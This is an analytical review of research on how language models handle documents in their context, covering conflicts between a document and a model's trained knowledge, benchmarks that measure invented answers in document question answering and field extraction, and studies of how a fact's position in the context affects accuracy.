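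Yang and colleagues shuffled the documents and measured the shares again to check whether the first document had led only because it was the most useful. The document that now came first still had the largest share in the same three categories, with 59.0%, 35.3% and 47.4%, so position itself matters. Shuffling would stop the same source from benefiting every time, though it can't make an individual summary fairer.

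The exact shares depend on the small scoring model, which may itself be biased toward early text. The method agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but that agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Changing the models' internal state to reduce the first document's influence provides better evidence. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on temporal conflicts from 19.5% to 38.7%, but a larger OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, improved by less than one percentage point on the same questions.

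Order had a much smaller effect when the answer was only yes or no. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 disputed questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, along with web pages on both sides. With one document for each side, Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the document supporting it came first. A summary can give more space to an early document even when the order wouldn't change a yes-or-no answer.

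Naphade found that repeating one document changed models' answers more often than adding distinct ones. Four models were given up to ten documents that all opposed their original answers. Distinct documents changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, and paraphrases of a single document did so in 70% to 77%. For Llama, distinct documents were more effective when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more effective as the number grew. Repetition may not explain the whole gap, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and they may read more clearly than paragraphs cut from web pages. Still, ten search results that copy one press release could outweigh several independent reports.

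In Naphade's tests, the models detected that the documents disagreed in about 90% of cases and assigned at least 76% of documents to the correct side. They were much worse at identifying what had influenced their answers. Llama 3.1 70B was right in only 26% of cases when picking the document whose removal would change its answer most.

### Which source should win by default

An instruction to rely on the document makes a model more faithful to it, whether the document is true or false. A model with no other sources can recognise a false claim only by using its own knowledge, which the instruction rules out. When Lai and Huang instructed models to use only the passage on post-cutoff events, the models adopted 88.5% to 95.0% of the false answers, and each adoption counts as a success by the standard of context-faithfulness.

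The trade-off is less strict when a misleading passage doesn't actually support the wrong answer. *MisleadQA* (2026) compared an ordinary prompt with one that required faithfulness to the context, using six models and 959 questions. For one kind of misleading passage, where the faithful response was to abstain, the stricter prompt cut the share of responses that gave the wrong answer suggested by the passage from 29% to 15%. It also cut correct answers from 57% to 7%, because the models abstained 78% of the time. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

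There is a good case for having models follow the document by default when it conflicts with what they learned in training. People usually supply a document because it contains something the model doesn't know, such as last week's news or the payment terms in the bakery owner's contract, which may differ from the usual ones. Users can also check an answer against a document, but they can't inspect the training data behind a remembered answer. And since Augenstein found few conflicts in the text that real search systems retrieve, a model that discounts its documents would often be guarding against a rare problem.

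The case for letting the model's knowledge override its documents is strongest when anyone can write those documents, as on the web. Someone who wants to mislead a search assistant can publish several versions of the same claim. The model is often right about well-established facts, and FutureBench suggests that a warning can protect those answers while barely reducing the model's use of true passages.

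For recent events, the choice between the warning prompt and the both-sources prompt depends on how many documents are false. On the 902 latest FutureBench questions, the warning prompt lowered o4-mini's adoption of false answers by 7.1 points compared with the both-sources prompt, but also lowered its accuracy on true passages by 2.5 points. If a false answer and a lost correct answer are equally bad, the warning prompt is better only when more than about 26% of the passages are false. If a false answer is five times as bad, the threshold drops to about 7%. Another model would have different thresholds, but a developer could calculate them the same way.

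A model can report what a document states and add that this contradicts what it learned in training. Instructions meant to enforce faithfulness can prevent this. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested a prompt that banned any added "knowledge, opinion, or judgment". In one category of sensitive social topics, the model had often restated the claim faithfully and added a separate disclaimer. The ban removed the disclaimers, and faithfulness in that category fell by 26.3 points.

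Loosening a prompt can also lead a model to make more unsupported claims. *MAM-AI* (2026) revised the prompt of a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar to stop the model from deflecting questions. With Google's Gemma 4, failures caused by refusing fell from 27 to 7, while answers containing claims that the documents didn't support rose from 28 to 55.

Asking for a disclaimer doesn't guarantee one, either. Lai and Huang retested o4-mini on 31 questions that it had answered correctly until the checking prompt led it to the planted false answer. This time they asked it to state what it knew, assess whether the passage agreed, and then answer. It gave the false answer again on 27 of the questions, and its responses mentioned neither its earlier answer nor any conflict.

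## Extraction and document questions with known answers

Most questions about a document involve no conflict. The model should report the answer if it is in the document and otherwise say that it's missing. To count mistakes, researchers need an answer key that is reliable in both cases. Confirming that a contract gives a payment date is easy, but proving that hundreds of pages never mention a cancellation fee requires reading them all. One solution is to invent the facts first and generate the documents from them.

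### Documents generated from invented facts

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, introduced a test called RIKER that does this in five steps:

1. Software invents people, companies, addresses and amounts, and records in a database how they are related. The database also lists which clauses each lease contains and which it lacks.
2. Templates turn the database into commercial leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations, with variations in tone, section order and standard wording. An agent who closes a lease can also appear in a field report and a staff evaluation, as in a real company's files. No language model writes any of this text.
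3. The software generates questions from the same database. Some ask for a fact from one document, such as the monthly rent, and others require the model to count or compare facts across several.
4. It also generates *probes*, which have no answer in the documents. Some ask about a plausible person or company that appears nowhere. Others ask about a field that a particular document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause.
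5. The model receives all the documents with the question, and a program compares its reply with the database. The correct reply to a probe is "unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent.

The fabrication rate is the share of probes the model gets wrong, and the grounding score is the share of single-document questions it gets right. The test needs no human annotators or model judge. Anyone can generate a new set of documents, so a model can't have memorised the answers in training.

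However, the scoring has only two outcomes for a probe, so if a model declines to answer in words the program doesn't recognise, the reply presumably counts as a fabrication.

### Fabrication rates for 35 open models

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, March 2026) reports a much larger test of this kind, which used 172 billion tokens and covered 35 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). All 35 answered questions about 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 also did so at 128,000, and 11 at 200,000.

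GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens, 1.19%. The median across models was about 25%, and only seven models were below 10%. At 200,000 tokens, no model was below 10%. These are best cases, because Roig took each model's lowest rate across several settings and types of hardware. GLM 4.5's rate at 32,000 tokens was 1.88% with the settings that gave it the highest overall accuracy.

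| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |

Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6 invented answers at the same rate at 32,000 tokens, so a test at only that length would not distinguish them on this measure. At 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Next invented answers to about one probe in ten and GLM 4.6 to about seven in ten. GLM 4.6 also became much worse at finding facts, with its grounding score falling from 95% to 58%. GLM 4.7 improved between the first two lengths and then got much worse, so testing at two lengths can also mislead.

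Models were tested only at context lengths they natively supported. Nine Qwen models had results only up to 32,000 tokens, and another 15 models only up to 128,000. The second group included GLM 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and two MiniMax models, which were four of the five models still below 10% at 128,000 tokens. The finding that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens therefore partly reflects which models were tested at that length.

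A fairer comparison uses only the 11 models that Roig tested at every length. Their median rate was 23% at 32,000 tokens, 22% at 128,000 and 41% at 200,000.

### Finding facts and inventing them

A model can be good at finding facts and still invent many. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same grounding scores at 32,000 tokens, 91% and 90%, but their fabrication rates were 3% and 50%. They would have scored about the same on a test with only answerable questions.

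Roig concludes that finding facts and avoiding fabrication are distinct abilities and only "weakly correlated". "Weakly" understates the relationship. In the study's main results at 32,000 tokens, the correlation between grounding and fabrication across the 35 models is about −0.7, so models that find facts well do tend to invent fewer. But there are many exceptions among the models with high grounding scores, so a high score does not rule out a high fabrication rate.

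Roig also concludes that a model's family predicts fabrication better than its size. In the Llama 3.1 family, the fabrication rates were 40% for the 8B model, 50% for the 70B and 27% for the 405B, so larger models did not reliably fabricate less. All three rates were far above those of GLM 4.5 and the smaller GLM 4.5 Air. Roig based this conclusion on comparing the rates and did not fit a statistical model that included both family and size.

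Model family only roughly predicts the fabrication rate, though, since the Qwen models ranged from 7% to 57%. Rates also varied widely between releases of the same size. The original Qwen3 4B fabricated answers to 57% of the probes, while a later release did so on 25%. DeepSeek V3 fabricated answers to 26%, and its successor V3.1 to 6%. The most likely explanation is that developers changed how they trained the models.

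### The effect of temperature

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, and developers often use zero for factual work. Roig tried temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 on 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware. Zero gave the highest overall accuracy in 60% of them, but one of the higher temperatures gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53%.

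The second figure doesn't show that raising the temperature usually helps, though Roig takes it to mean that a temperature of zero can increase fabrication for most models. It compares zero with three higher temperatures, so if temperature made no difference, one of the higher three would do best about 75% of the time. Zero did best in 47% of the combinations, nearly twice what chance would give. Temperature also had little effect on overall accuracy, and the gap between a model's best and worst temperatures rarely exceeded three percentage points.

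There is better evidence that a temperature of zero makes models repeat themselves endlessly. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its responses at zero and 2% at 1.0. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the rates were 2.59% and 0.05%.

### What limits the RIKER results

The March study included no closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and its open models were those available around Christmas 2025, so its rates are not reliable estimates of those for current frontier models.

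The documents are also cleaner than most real files, with no scanning errors or contradictions, and they are all in English. Roig presents success on RIKER as necessary but not sufficient for reliability on real documents.

Longer contexts in RIKER also contain more documents. The 2025 study used 110 documents at 32,000 tokens, 369 at 128,000 and 637 at 200,000, and the number of leases rose from 10 to 60. This adds *distractors*, text that resembles the relevant text but doesn't answer the question. If a lease has no pet deposit, a model with 59 other leases in its context has many more deposits it could report by mistake than a model with nine others. The higher fabrication rates could come from length, distractors or both.

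The choice of questions also affects the measured rate. In the 2025 study, Qwen3 Next had a fabrication rate of 40.9% at 32,000 tokens, based on only about 11 probes. A follow-up in the same paper used 150 probes in each set of questions and found 19.9%. The 2026 study found 7.04%, but it reported the best result from four temperatures, while the earlier tests used only one. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate in all three tests, so the top of the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

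Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses, and acknowledges that nobody has replicated the 2026 findings with a different test.

### The same question with and without evidence

RIKER uses different questions for present and absent facts, so the two sets may differ in other ways. The paired test that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 avoids this problem by using the same questions with and without the evidence.

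For most of the questions, the researchers removed the answer by having a model rewrite the passage. Two postgraduate students then checked whether the new version still supported the answer, and they rejected more than a fifth of the rewrites. For another 1,000 questions, which require facts from more than one passage, the researchers replaced one of the necessary passages with an irrelevant one.

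The prompt told all 39 models to use only the passages, not to guess, and to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, but 35 of them answered without evidence much more often than they wrongly abstained. The best performer, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B in its reasoning mode, both answered correctly with the evidence and abstained without it for 64% of the questions. Llama 3.1 70B answered 71% correctly with the evidence and abstained on 71% without it, but did both for only 50%.

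Reasoning before answering usually increased fabrication. Zhang and colleagues ran 12 Qwen models with and without reasoning mode, and ten answered more of the questions that lacked evidence when reasoning was on. Qwen3.6-27B answered 28% of these questions without reasoning and 57% with it. Qwen3.5-9B was the main exception, falling from 32% to 17%. The researchers suggest that training may be the cause, since developers often reward correct answers and treat abstentions as wrong.

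The rates were highest on the questions meant to require several passages, but some of those answers may have been legitimate. One of the test's two sources for these questions is a dataset called HotpotQA. Roig cites earlier work which found that nearly 61% of its questions need only one step of reasoning, so some could still be answerable after one passage is removed. A language model also classified all the replies, which adds another source of error.

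Zhang and colleagues then trained four small models on similar examples. When questions lacked evidence, Llama 3.1 8B answered 57% of the multi-passage ones and 45% of the single-passage ones before training. After training on matched pairs, these rates fell to 18% and 14%. When questions had evidence, the trained model wrongly abstained on 11% of the multi-passage ones and 8% of the single-passage ones, up from about 6% on both.

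The training worked badly when the answerable and unanswerable examples came from different datasets. In one version, all the answerable examples were multi-passage questions and all the unanswerable ones were single-passage questions. The model then answered 63% of multi-passage questions that lacked evidence and declined 62% of single-passage questions that had it. It had apparently learned to recognise the question type instead of checking for evidence.

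### Invented values in fixed fields

Businesses and hospitals often use models to fill in a fixed set of fields from a document, such as the borrower and loan amount in a credit agreement. A *schema* lists the fields and the type of value each one accepts. If the document doesn't contain a value for a field, the model should leave that field empty.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) compares the output with an answer key to separate misread values from omissions, which lose true information, and fabrications, which put false information into a database.

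However, their main results don't report these errors separately. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, filled in only 4.6% of all fields correctly across 35 documents. Much of the shortfall came from models failing to produce usable output. No model returned a valid file for the company filings, whose 369-field schema accounted for 84% of the fields scored. The two Claude models scored zero on credit agreements because Anthropic's service rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages. In the valid files, 73% of the fields were correct, but it isn't clear how many of the errors were inventions.

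A second, unrelated benchmark named *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limitation. The researchers tested 14 systems on 370 business documents and found that the characteristic error on dense forms was inventing values for blank fields. On dense documents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 95.4% and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 82.4%. These scores combine inventions with misreadings, missed values and credit for fields correctly left blank, so a system could score well on a mostly blank form while returning very little. The researchers work for the company that makes the top-ranked product.

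Even a measure labelled as a hallucination rate can combine different errors. *EviBench* (2026), which tests models on product data with missing or conflicting evidence, counts an output as a hallucination if any of these is true:

- It gives a value when it should have abstained.
- It cites a source that the model did not receive.
- It gives a wrong value where the answer key has one.

An output with several of these errors counts once. Outputs in the wrong format don't count, so the rate needs to be read alongside the share of valid outputs.

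The rate also depends on the denominator. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test on Indian outpatient prescriptions, includes a rate that divides unsupported values by all the values a model returned. The model used by the company in the first section invented values for a quarter of the blank fields, but its rate by this measure is below 3% if only inventions count as unsupported.

Medical benchmarks make some of the most useful distinctions between types of error. *RxScribe Bench* separates invented clinical values, which could mislead a doctor, from invented administrative details. For *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset built from hospital discharge summaries, clinicians labelled fabrications and omissions separately from wrong attributes, such as an incorrect dosage. Another label covered items that stayed close to the original wording but changed its clinical meaning.

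Hallucination rates can differ greatly between fields on the same form, so an average across the whole form can hide a problem in one field. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), a study of handwritten clinical forms, found a rate of 1.0 for the field recording how staff had estimated a baby's due date and 0.98 for the field recording a family history of tuberculosis. In the due-date field, models reported a selected option when no box was clearly marked, apparently because they treated the printed layout as an answer.

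Errors in the answer key can distort all of these rates. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports substantial errors in every public benchmark it reviewed. If an annotator misses a value and leaves its field blank in the key, a model that extracts the value correctly will appear to have invented it.

### Allowing a "not stated" answer

Suppose a schema has a field for whether a patient lives alone, and the field accepts only "yes" or "no". If the doctor's note doesn't include this information, the model has to make up an answer. Adding a "not stated" option lets it answer correctly.

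*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) includes a prompt that separates "no" from "not_documented" for 17 clinical fields. "No" requires explicit evidence, such as a patient denying alcohol use, and "not_documented" covers notes that don't address the subject. The prompt also tells the model that most notes will have many undocumented fields. Without "not_documented", a database would record a patient who denied drinking and a patient nobody asked the same way.

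Allowing models to reply "I don't know" doesn't ensure that they will. All 39 models in the paired test had this option, and most still answered too often. But Zhang and colleagues included the option in every run, so their results can't show how much it lowered the fabrication rate. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same documents with and without the option, and count omissions as well as fabrications.

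Developers can also remove the option to leave a field empty by accident. Many AI services have a structured-output mode, which restricts the model's choice of tokens so that its output fits the schema. Ferguson and colleagues point out that a model working from an ordinary prompt can skip a field or leave it empty, but in this mode it has to fill in every mandatory field. If the schema doesn't accept an empty value there, the model has to supply a value even when the document doesn't contain one.

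## Tests of where in the context a fact sits

A model can miss a fact in its context, possibly because of where the fact sits. To test this, researchers keep the question and the documents the same and move only the text that holds the answer. Asking about clauses on different pages of a contract, for example, wouldn't show whether position matters, because some clauses are harder to understand than others.

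### How the tests work

The usual test has four steps:

1. Choose a question and one document that answers it.
2. Add other documents that don't answer it, often 19 of them.
3. Ask the question with the useful document in first place, then again with it in fifth place, tenth place and so on.
4. Repeat this for hundreds of questions and work out the accuracy at each position.

Any change in accuracy that comes only from the move is *position bias*. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measure it as the difference between the best and worst positions. If *A*(*k*) is the share of questions a model answers correctly with the useful document in position *k*, then

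gap = max *A*(*k*) − min *A*(*k*)

A model that scores 76% at its best position and 54% at its worst has a gap of 22 points.

The gap doesn't show which position is worst. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) instead uses a signed measure, subtracting recall at the start of the context from recall near the question. The result is usually positive for large models reading natural text, because they recall facts better near the question. But this measure leaves out the middle of the context, where many of the best-known failures occur.

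### The U-shaped curve in models from 2023

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) made this kind of test well known in *Lost in the Middle*. For each of 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, they gave each model 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, followed by the question. One passage contained the answer. The others were distractors, which a search system had ranked most relevant among the passages without the answer. The table gives accuracy with 20 passages, by the position of the one containing the answer.

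| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 4.5 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 4.2 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores form a U when plotted against the answer's position. This pattern, in which a model uses facts in the middle of its context least reliably, is now known as *lost in the middle*. With the answer in the tenth passage, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the 56.1% it got with no passages. Given only the passage containing the answer, it scored 88.3%, so the distractors lowered its score by 12.5 points even with the answer in the best position.

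The effect was much weaker in two of the four models, Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, which had gaps of less than five points. LongChat's scores mostly fell as the fact moved later in the context and barely recovered at the end. The often-quoted 22-point drop was measured in one model from 2023.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the order of the distractors explained the U-shaped curve. Search results normally put the best match first, so a model might have learned to rely on early passages. The curve remained when they shuffled the distractors and said in the prompt that the order was random. It also remained when they replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, although every model's accuracy rose. On a sample of 500 questions, GPT-4 was more accurate than the other models but still had a U-shaped curve.

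"Lost in the Middle" also tested retrieval with almost no natural language involved. Models received a list of up to 300 pairs of random codes and had to return the partner of one code. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect wherever the pair sat, while a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a larger context window fell to 45.6% at its worst position. Putting the request before the list as well as after it raised that model's score to 100%. These models process text from left to right, so a request that appears only at the end can't affect how they process the list. Repeating the request did little for the questions about Wikipedia passages, so its late placement can't be the main cause of the U-shaped accuracy curve on that task.

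### Twenty documents and newer models

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published results from a similar test on eight newer models, with reasoning mode off. They used 20 documents and 500 questions in each of four languages: English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Model | English | Average of four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
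| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that position bias shrinks as models grow. The smallest model had the largest gap and GPT-5.2 had the smallest, but there is little trend among the models in between. DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, has the same average gap as Qwen3-8B, partly because of a 6.2-point gap in Arabic.

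Gaps this small are also hard to tell from chance. The formula can't give a negative number, so any random variation raises the result. Suppose position had no effect on a model, but its answers to 100 of the 500 questions were decided by coin toss at each position. The five scores would still differ by luck, and the gap would average about 2.3 points. GPT-5.2 could therefore average 2.2 without having any position bias.

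The bias is probably real for other models, because most of them still had a U-shaped curve, and the low point would not repeatedly fall in the middle by chance. *General Decision Models* (2026) also found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 were least accurate when the evidence was near the middle, in contexts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers, was also least accurate there, scoring 80.4% when the evidence was in the middle fifth.

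Part of the fall from 22 points to 2 may come from an easier test. Li and colleagues drew their filler documents at random from the same dataset, which makes the useful document easier to spot, whereas Liu and colleagues chose passages that closely resembled the right one.

Reasoning before answering seems to reduce the effect of position. Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length as "nearly immune to position bias". For document questions, their evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, whose accuracy varied less across positions with reasoning on. They also examined 65 questions on which reasoning had improved DeepSeek-V3.2's results. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents on about 25 and had missed the most relevant document on about 18. They found no clear cause for the rest.

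They also moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions from A through D. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the gap for six of the eight models. Qwen3-235B's gap, for example, fell from 12.1 to 2.7 points. GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 3.4.

### A maths problem buried among other problems

The tests so far leave the question at the end and move a fact. In May 2026, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved the task itself. Their test, Context Rot Evaluation, uses maths word problems of the kind children solve at school. The problem sits either at the end of the context, just before the model's reply, or in the middle. The researchers filled the remaining space in one of three ways:

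- other maths problems with worked solutions
- other maths problems without solutions
- unrelated prose from Wikipedia and news articles.

The tests covered nine models at 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle of the longest context. The last four models in the table are newer releases from the same companies as four of the first five. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 60,000 tokens of filler, to leave space for its reasoning.

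| Model | Worked solutions | Unanswered problems | Unrelated prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | Not reported |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −34 | Not reported |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | Not reported |

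Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems when they were at the end of a context filled with worked solutions, and 8% when they were in the middle. It solved every problem in the middle when the surrounding text was unrelated prose, so the middle position lowered accuracy only in combination with the worked solutions.

Three of the four newer models coped well with filler made of worked solutions, but none did with unanswered problems, which lowered their scores by 16 to 56 points across the three context lengths. Three of the newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had reasoning mode on, so reasoning didn't prevent these drops.

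Each figure is based on only 50 problems, so one problem changes a score by two points, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The largest drops are far too large to be due to chance, and MiMo-v2-Flash scored 8% in one run and 12% in a second with a different random seed. Middling results are less reliable. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 76% of the problems placed in the middle of unanswered ones in one run and 90% in another.

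When the problem they were asked to solve was in the middle, the models often seem to have solved a filler problem instead. In the first five models, 76% of the wrong answers at that position matched the correct answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% when the problem was at the end. Some matches are coincidences, because the answers are often small whole numbers, but that should be true at both positions. When the filler problems came without solutions, the models had no answer to copy, so a model that gave a filler problem's answer had probably worked it out and could still do the maths.

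Results from repeating the right problem at the end support this. At 8,000 tokens, a second copy there brought all nine models within four points of their normal score for that position. A second copy in the middle helped less reliably, raising Kimi k2.5 from 40% to 92% but leaving Qwen2.5-7B at 4%. At 64,000 tokens, the copy at the end left Qwen2.5-7B 10 points short and GLM-4.7-FlashX 12 points short. Zhang, Huang and colleagues present this as a diagnostic check and not a proven remedy, though repeating an instruction at the end of a long prompt takes little effort.

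The nine models also did worse on multiple-choice science questions placed in the middle of the context, by 6 to 40 points, but only Qwen2.5-7B's drop was statistically significant. The researchers never put the task at the start of the context, so their results don't show whether accuracy follows a U-shaped curve or falls steadily with distance from the end.

Developers' published results are unlikely to show such drops. Zhang, Huang and colleagues looked for seven families of long-context tests in the documentation of the four newer models and found none in the main results tables, which mostly covered coding, agent tasks and general knowledge.

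### Why the results differ

Both 2026 studies tested DeepSeek-V4. Its gap was 2.7 points on English document questions, but it lost 16 to 32 points when the task was placed among unanswered maths problems. Neither the model's age nor context length can explain that difference. Longer contexts may lower accuracy at every position, but the 32-point loss came in the shortest context.

The results probably differ mainly because the tests require the model to find different things. In the document tests, the question always comes last in the context, so the task is clear and the model only has to locate a fact. In Context Rot Evaluation, the model has to work out which of many problems to solve, and when the right one is in the middle, the text closest to its reply is a different problem. Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from the other problems may describe the result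 better than sensitivity to position.

The first kind of test resembles a search assistant that puts the user's question after its documents. The second is closer to an assistant working through a long email thread, where the request that matters is on page 20 and other people's requests follow it.

The type of filler affects accuracy in both kinds of test. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment with Llama 2 and MPT, two older open models. Distractors lowered accuracy wherever the useful document sat, and a single one caused a sharp drop. Random documents did not lower accuracy when the useful document was next to the question.

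The effect of a fact's position can also depend on the task. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Accuracy was lowest in the middle when models answered questions about specific details or filled in a missing paragraph. But when choosing the sentence that belonged in a gap, most models did best in the middle.

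Average accuracy on the sentence task was only 21%, so that peak is not evidence of good reading. The researchers suggest that sentences in the middle of a report contain names and facts that also appear nearby, so a model can match words without following the argument. Sentences near the beginning and end are more alike and easier to confuse. Natural documents have this drawback because their beginning, middle and end contain different material. The team did vary position alone in one respect, by moving the instructions. Accuracy rose for gaps near the instructions and fell for those further away.

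### A bias that exists before training

One explanation for the U-shaped curve is that it comes from the design of the models. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that a model favours both ends of its context before it has learned anything. The argument concerns transformers, the type of program behind most current language models, and has four steps:

1. A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, every token takes in information from itself and earlier tokens, but never from later ones. This restriction is called causal masking.
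2. Training teaches the model which earlier tokens matter. Before training it has no preferences, so each token takes a roughly equal average of everything up to and including itself.
3. After one layer, the last token holds an equal share of every token. In the second layer, it averages over tokens that are already averages. The first token is part of all of them, and the last token is part of only its own. Each further layer increases the first token's advantage.
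4. Every layer also adds its input to its output, through what engineers call a residual connection. This gives the last token a direct route to the model's output, so its own information isn't diluted.

The effect appears even in a text of three tokens. The table shows each token's share of influence on the output, calculated with Chowdhury's equations. The last row assumes that half of the information in each layer passes through unchanged.

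| | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

For a long text and *H* layers without residual connections, the influence of a token at position *x*, where 0 is the start and 1 is the end, is

*ρ*(*x*) = (ln 1/*x*)^(*H*−1) ÷ (*H*−1)!

The predicted influence of a position on the model's output is very large near the start of the context and, with 24 layers, practically zero at the midpoint. Residual connections raise the influence of the middle and add a spike at the last token. Chowdhury measured how strongly each position affected the output of an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, and the order of the positions matched the prediction almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.99). The method for encoding word order, which other researchers had blamed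 for the position bias, made no difference before training.

### Whether the bias is inevitable

Chowdhury calls the "lost in the middle" effect a "structural inevitability" of these models, but also says the paper does not claim the bias is insurmountable. The evidence supports the more cautious statement.

In Qwen2-0.5B, the most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential one before training, and about 1,000 times after. Accuracy can vary much less than influence, so a trained model can still use facts in the middle of its context. The best and worst positions differed by only about two points for GPT-5.2, and in 2023 Claude-1.3 could already retrieve codes from anywhere in a list. A trained model can learn to give most of its attention to the few tokens that matter instead of averaging over everything. Chowdhury accepts that influence is not a direct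 measure of retrieval accuracy, and tested only one trained model, with half a billion parameters.

The theory also leaves part of the U-shaped curve unexplained. In its equations, only the last token gets the advantage at the end, and in most of these tests that token is part of the prompt that follows the documents. The last document therefore gets no such boost before training. Chowdhury found that training spreads the advantage over roughly the last 10% to 15% of the text, so the right-hand side of the curve depends on training as well as the model's design.

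Older results support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B did better only with facts near the end of its context, while the 13B and 70B versions did better with facts near either end, even though all three have the design that the theory describes. They also tested Flan-UL2, which reads its input without causal masking. On texts no longer than those in its training, its accuracy varied by just 1.9 points with the fact's position, which fits the theory, but on longer texts it too did worse with facts in the middle.

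Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured the influence of each position in four trained models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B. The preference for recent words grew steadily from layer to layer, while a slight preference for early words faded. They mostly used ten-word passages, so we can't infer much about contracts from the results, but the middle positions did have less influence in fifty-word passages.

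The most direct test of inevitability is to try to train the bias away. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, did so in November 2026, starting from an account of how training data can teach a preference for certain positions. When a search system supplies the training passages, the most convincing distractors usually come first. A passage that looks like an answer is then more likely to be a decoy in first place than in fifteenth. A well-trained model would therefore judge the passage in position *j* by

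log(chance that the answer is in position *j*) + log(how typical the passage is of answers ÷ how typical it is of distractors in position *j*)

If the answer is equally likely to be anywhere and the distractors are in random order, neither term depends on position, so there is no basis for favoring one position over another. The researchers put the useful document in a random place among 20 and shuffled the rest. They then trained each model to reproduce the answer it had given with only the useful document in its context. For Vicuna-7B, an older open model, this took 2,287 examples and less than an hour on one graphics processor.

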